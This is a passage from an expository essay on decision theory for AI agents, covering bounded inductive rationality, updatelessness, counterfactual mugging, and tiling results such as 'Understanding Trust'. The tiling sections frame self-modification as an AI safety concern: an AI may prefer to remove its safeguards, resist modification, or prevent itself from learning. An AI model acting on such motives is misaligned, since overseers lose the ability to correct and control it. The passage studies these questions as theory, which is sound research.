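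Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist and can run on a computer. Their construction holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it predicts, up to that budget. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines what the agent does, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but a small allowance lets each one bid again from time to time. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

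They also prove that if an option reliably pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify it efficiently, the agent will earn at least that amount on average. The agent also learns to value unpredictable options correctly. For example, when offered a choice between a fixed sum and a distant binary digit of pi, which pays 0 or 1, it learns to take the digit when the sum is below ½ and the sum when it is above ½. This assumes that nobody with the agent's computing power can predict the digits better than chance.

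Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the present round. But they can also settle on almost any other pattern that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation. All these results concern the long run and don't cover what an agent should do the first time it faces a problem.

The theory is also not updateless. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally agree with EDT, for example by taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose such an agent faces counterfactual mugging repeatedly. On tails, refusing always yields what the hypothesis "refuse and expect to keep the $100" predicts. On heads, the agent has no choice to make, and it learns to expect whatever Omega pays. The agent learns to refuse on tails, because if it kept paying, its estimates would be right on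 heads but too high on tails, and therefore too high on average.

The agent would learn to pay if it had to choose a whole policy *before* the toss in each round, because the policy of paying has the higher average reward. Bounded inductive rationality can therefore help an agent evaluate policies without knowing which one it will choose. The theory leaves whoever sets up the problem to decide whether the agent should choose among policies or acts.

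### Knowing one's choice too soon

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone choosing between $5 and $10 usually knows that she will take the $10, and may even think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this odd belief does no harm, because it counts against the worse option. A formal agent can instead get stuck knowing that it will take the $5, with an equally odd belief that counts against the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't know how people avoid this.

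For now, an agent that compares its options by proof or by conditional probability has to finish the comparison before it learns what its decision program S returns, even though logic may already have fixed that output.

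## Checking that the agent will keep to its own rule

A decision theory can recommend good actions today and also recommend that the agent switch to another theory tomorrow. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues treat this as a kind of inconsistency. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The properties then repeat over time, as a tile repeats across a floor.

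They define tiling through trust between "agent-moments", each being the agent as it is when making a single decision. An earlier agent-moment trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. Their motive is AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the AI system would rather remove it.

### Why an updateful agent would rewrite itself

Suppose an EDT agent learns on Monday that Omega will play counterfactual mugging with her on Tuesday, for the usual $100 and $10,000. She is updateful, so she knows that her later self will refuse to pay after seeing tails, which makes the game worth nothing to her. If she could rewrite herself on Monday to be someone who pays, the game would be worth $4,950 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the rewrite.

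CDT fails to tile even in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent who expects to face the problem would rewrite herself to take one box, but only against predictors that examine her after the rewrite, because she can't affect earlier predictions. The resulting agent follows neither CDT nor UDT.

A UDT1.1 agent has nothing to gain from rewriting herself on Monday, because her policy already includes paying on tails.

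Tiling alone is little reason to favor an agent's design. An agent with a strong aversion to being modified would tile, whatever else it did, and so would a UDT1.1 agent with an absurd prior.

### Whether only complete updatelessness is stable

Soto makes a stronger claim about agents that maximise expected value using the probabilities they hold when they act. He says such an agent can be sure of building an identical successor only if it is completely updateless, meaning that it decides by its current prior and never changes it.

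If stability means stability in every possible problem, he is right. Omega can base a mugging on any fact that the agent doesn't yet know and would use after learning it, and the agent would then gain by rewriting herself to ignore that fact. But an agent who never meets such problems can update and still be stable. For example, an agent predicting the colours of balls from Dai's urn gains nothing by fixing her answers in advance, because updating leads her to the same answers.

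Soto doesn't conclude that agents should be completely updateless. He isn't sure a person's present state of mind could settle what to do in every future situation. He compares the attempt to planning a move in a board game and then finding that the rules forbid it. He thinks real agents are closer to a version of Demski's policy selection in which the small early agent also learns, but much more slowly than the large agent it instructs. Such an agent would pay Omega for a long time but eventually change its mind.

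This kind of agent isn't stable. In Demski's example of Omega returning every week about the same coin, each week's deal is worth $4,950 by the small agent's starting prior. If the small agent foresees that after a hundred weeks it will have learned enough to stop paying, it has a reason to prevent itself from learning. The open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues have a similar problem. By Alice's original prior, being open to new possibilities only makes her easier to exploit, so if she could foresee this, she would want to close her mind.

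Stability is therefore always worth having when judged by the agent's prior. But this is weak support when the prior is in doubt, as it is for an agent whose broad initial prior included Lizard World.

An updateful agent's instability also needn't last. The EDT agent who rewrites herself on Monday uses Monday's beliefs as her prior for Tuesday's coin, and by Monday she may have learned a great deal. She may be better off than an agent who kept her original prior. The instability is a problem for anyone who has to predict her, because they can't tell from her original rule what she will become. An engineer relying on safeguards has good reason to worry about that. For a person deciding how to live, I think it's reasonable to accept some instability in order to be able to learn.

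### Proving that a successor is sound

Early research on tiling studied agents that act only on proofs. Suppose such an agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and builds a successor that also uses PA and acts only when it has proved an action safe. The first agent can't foresee every action its successor will consider, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

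For each action, the guarantee has the form "if PA proves φ, then φ", where φ is the claim that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it proves φ. The first agent would therefore have to prove for itself that each of its successor's actions is safe, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to an agent that rewrites itself. Before doing so, the agent wants to be sure that everything it proves afterwards will be true, but it can't establish this even about its present reasoning. It may therefore be unable to approve an exact copy of itself. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe but fails to prove itself safe. A small change to the rule lets it trust itself.

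The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms. An agent that assumes PA is sound can trust a successor that uses PA alone. But if every generation does this, each has weaker axioms than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes two earlier constructions that avoid this decline. In each, every agent in an endless line can justify activating the next, and the agents' proving power never falls below a set level. The paper also suggests making the successor an assistant that proves theorems but cannot act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean forbidding changes to certain parts of its code.

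An agent that maximises expected utility can rely on a successor without a guarantee that the successor's reasoning is sound. Suppose the agent can do a job itself, with a result worth 60, or build a more capable successor whose result will be worth 100 if its reasoning is sound and nothing if it isn't. Building the successor is better whenever the chance that its reasoning is sound is above 60 per cent.

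As Armstrong noticed, Löb's theorem therefore doesn't rule out such an agent. Logical inductors, for example, learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. An inductor that finds out it will later give some claim a probability of 90 per cent should, roughly speaking, move to 90 per cent now. Demski and colleagues set out to show that some agent tiles, which Armstrong had not done.

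### What "Understanding Trust" proves

In this model, some of the agent's actions are self-modifications, which fix in advance how it will respond to some other observation. Every self-modification has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. One finds a policy's *effective policy* by replacing each self-modification with its imitation and writing in the responses that the modification would have forced.

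The result for UDT1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. Under this assumption, an agent can get less utility for walking east, because it could have walked west, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an unfair world could give less utility to agents that tile, meaning those that keep to their own rule.

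UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof is that any such policy has an effective policy that behaves the same way without self-modification, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. The agent may still be indifferent between them, and the theorem doesn't cover how it breaks ties.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation and no part of it has to trust another. They want a result that respects the Vingean Principle, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's name for the idea that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. A powerful agent can't work out its response to everything in advance.

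UDT1, which chooses one response at a time, is more promising here, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. A UDT1 agent that takes $10 only because it expects to take $10 on the other side of the coin has a reason to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent. The simplest theorem for UDT1 therefore assumes Policy Coordination, which requires that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own. Under this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

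Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem nearly assumes its conclusion. The agent trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five other assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes isn't another self-modification |
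| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, given that one would make the forced response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving one of two responses to be whichever belongs to the best pair is worth at least as much as the best pair |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it needn't know what UDT1 will recommend |

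Suppose a robot can either recharge tonight or solder its circuits so that it must deliver a parcel tomorrow. Recharging and then delivering is worth 10. Pretending to solder and then delivering is worth 8, because the battery will be low. The argument against soldering goes as follows.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then delivering the parcel, which is 8.
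2. If the robot will deliver the parcel anyway, the best it can do tonight without modifying itself is at least as good. That is to recharge, for 10.
3. The best pair of actions for tonight and tomorrow must be at least as good as that. Suppose it is still recharging and delivering.
4. The robot hasn't worked out what it will do tomorrow. But by Faith in Joint Argmax, recharging tonight and then doing whatever belongs to the best pair is worth at least 10.
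5. By Action Coordination, whatever belongs to the best pair is also what will look best to the robot tomorrow.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is certain that it will do what looks best. So recharging is worth at least 10 without any further condition, and soldering is worth 8.

The robot trusts itself because it knows how it decides, even though it hasn't predicted its decision. This improves on the theorem for UDT1.1.

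Step 4 is the weak point. Suppose the robot isn't sure that its judgement tomorrow will pick the best action, so it values recharging and leaving the rest to that judgement at only 7. It will then solder, because a guaranteed delivery is worth 8. Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that rules out this doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

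They also admit that their limits on self-modification are severe. They assume that a single modification can't change the agent's whole way of deciding, and that modifications always succeed. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. This is hard to arrange without contradiction, and no known system does it with a feasible amount of computing.

### Agents that learn logical facts

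None of these theorems covers an agent that learns logical facts as it computes. *Understanding Trust* ends with conjectures about how to extend them.

A logical inductor's early beliefs are a poor basis for a policy, which is also a problem for policy selection. The agent should act as if it had updated whenever that does no harm. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses, then asks for $10 if the coin goes against the agent and pays $100 if it goes the agent's way.

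If Omega considers only what she would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, she should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the chance of the coin going against her is below 10/11. If ten practice tosses in a row go against her, her estimate is 11/12, so she should refuse. If Omega instead pays out in proportion to how often she would hand over the $10 across all the practice tosses she *might* have seen, she should treat the coin as fair and always pay, even after ten bad tosses. In both cases she updates on exactly what Omega updates on, as *Doubts about Updatelessness* also recommends.

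For logical facts, it isn't clear what corresponds to the practice tosses. An agent that thinks for longer changes many of its beliefs at once without observing anything. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire belief state as the observation, so that a policy maps belief states to actions. But a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be longer than any sentence that has one. The inductor would therefore have no probability for the sentence describing its own next state.

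Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian Logical Induction, supplies these missing probabilities. It requires that today's probability for a claim equal the average of the probabilities the inductor might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For example, an inductor that gives "the digit is even" a probability of one half could expect to move to 0 or 1 tomorrow with equal chances. But it could also meet the requirement by being certain that its probabilities won't change, which would give any actual change a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues think that further conditions might fix such problems. One condition, from Soto, is that an inductor that believes a general law should also believe its instances, even those too long for it to have considered. They have not proved that the result tiles.

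*Seeking Collaborators*, a statement of Demski's research plans, mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Demski hopes to improve on that result with his and Soto's work on logical updatelessness.

### Later versions and a follow-up

Demski regards his next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), as a small improvement. The paper drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that always work, according to *Understanding Trust project update*. Instead, the agent estimates that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking into a wall.

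*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, relaxes the assumption behind step 4 by letting the agent undervalue its later judgement by some amount ε. The error does not grow over the course of the proof, so self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The robot that undervalues its judgement by 3 gains 1 by soldering, which is within that limit.

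The follow-up then argues that the error averages to zero over many rounds for the agents that Oesterheld and colleagues designed, which test each hypothesis by following its advice. This argument also assumes either that the agent's choices on different observations are suitably independent or that the agent keeps trying every combination of ordinary responses. A weaker version of the theorem needs neither assumption, but it doesn't guarantee the agent the best possible result.

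The argument that errors pass through unchanged is simple and looks right. The long-run result is less reassuring, because an average that falls to zero still allows errors in early rounds, and one permanent rewrite then is enough to end the agent's use of the rule. *Understanding Trust* raises the related difficulty that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, since it never sees all the consequences.

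Demski has since moved away from the updateless case. His mentoring page, *Abram Demski*, says he now studies trust between updateful logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. *What comes with cheap math?* presents early results from that work, which were produced largely with an AI system and only partly checked by people. It acknowledges that the model takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updatelessness.

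### Whether a single decision can be incoherent

Every theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but one forum argument holds that an updateless agent has no reason to. The usual case for maximising expected utility is that an agent who doesn't will make decisions that clash with one another. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so it has no others to clash with. Its separate actions all carry out that choice, though they may look incoherent, as when it hands over $100 for nothing.

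Most of the standard arguments for coherence involve several decisions. For example, a bookie sells an agent a set of bets that each look fair by her probabilities but together are sure to lose her money. An agent who chooses a policy for the whole series can see that buying every bet is worse than buying none, whatever happens. She only needs to reject sure losses to avoid this, and she can do that without having probabilities.

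Demski and colleagues add that such arguments assume the bookie knows no more than the agent. While an agent is still computing, there is no sharp line between what she knows and what she doesn't, so logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit her *easily*.

Cyclical preferences are a problem even for a single decision. Suppose an agent holding an apple prefers a pear to the apple, a plum to the pear, and the apple to the plum, and would pay a cent for each swap. After three swaps she has her apple back and is three cents poorer. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help. She prefers one swap to none, two to one, and three to two, but also none to three, so she has no best policy. The forum argument is therefore too strong if it means that a single decision needs no consistency at all.

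We can also recover something like expected utility from one decision if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent values what happens in each separately, and she may randomise. Under these conditions, any policy that no alternative beats in every world is best for some set of weights on the worlds, a result that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. In counterfactual mugging, paying is best if the weight on heads is more than a hundredth of the weight on tails, and refusing is best if it is less.

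So an agent who makes one sensible choice for her whole life will behave like an expected-utility maximiser with *some* weights. But this doesn't show that the weights should match the coin's chances. An agent who picks the policy with the best worst case refuses to pay Omega, since paying could cost her $100 and refusing costs nothing. She is as updateless as Dai's agent, and no bookie can sell her a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If updatelessness removed the reason to maximise expected utility, it would also remove the reason to pay.

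The forum argument ends with the caveat that it seems natural to want some consistency between one action and the next, and that if this is natural, one may question updatelessness instead of expected utility.

The tiling theorem for UDT1.1 would hold either way, because its proof works for any ranking that gives two policies the same rank when they have the same effective policy. The main theorem for UDT1 depends much more on expected utility, because the robot has to put a value on a choice it hasn't yet worked out.

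### Whether beliefs and values come apart

One standard argument for expected utility starts from axioms about how an agent ranks uncertain prospects, rather than from a series of decisions. Under the most disputed axiom, independence, an agent who prefers prize A to prize B should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, if she gets prize C otherwise in both cases. This seems reasonable because she will get only one of the prizes, so they can't affect each other. Dai argued in 2009 that independence makes little sense when an agent is unsure which of several copies she is, because all the outcomes then happen to one copy or another.

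He later gave an example in which an agent can take a free box containing an apple, a free box containing an orange, or a box that costs a penny and contains one or the other, depending on a coin toss. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about fruit and money never buys the third box, because its average value can't exceed that of the better fruit. But a UDT agent ranks what happens in all the worlds together. She may prefer an apple in world P1 and an orange in world P2 to the same fruit in both, and so pay the penny.

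Dai's readers objected that expected-utility maximisers can like variety too, and may, for example, want an orange after a week of apples. This objection misses the point because each world in the example contains only one piece of fruit. Another reader said that the agent could keep her penny and toss it to choose between the free boxes. That is a valid objection to the story as told, but Dai treated the boxes as a way to frame a question about preferences.

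A better objection is that a utility function can take the outcomes of all the worlds as its input. Dai's original formula already allows this, as with the agent who wanted a library to survive in at least one world. An agent who prefers variety across worlds violates independence between the worlds, but she still maximises an expected utility by that formula.

Dai instead concludes from the example that the agent has no belief about whether P1 or P2 is the real world. A belief would show up as a weight on one world's outcome, but the agent's preference can't be split into a value for each world.

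Even when it can be split, the weights are ambiguous, because they could reflect either how likely the agent thinks each outcome is or how much she cares about it. Suppose one agent thinks the coin is fair but cares 1/200 as much about what happens on heads as on tails, while another cares equally about both but thinks the chance of heads is 1/201. Both give heads 1/200 of the weight they give tails, so both refuse to pay Omega. An updateful agent would eventually reveal which she was, because coin tosses would change her beliefs but not her values. An updateless agent keeps the same weights throughout, so the tosses wouldn't reveal which she was.

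This complicates the proposals for repairing a bad prior. An agent who gives Lizard World half the total weight may be badly mistaken about where she lives, or she may care a great deal about lizards. Evidence that she lives on Earth should correct the mistake, but gives her no reason to care less about lizards.
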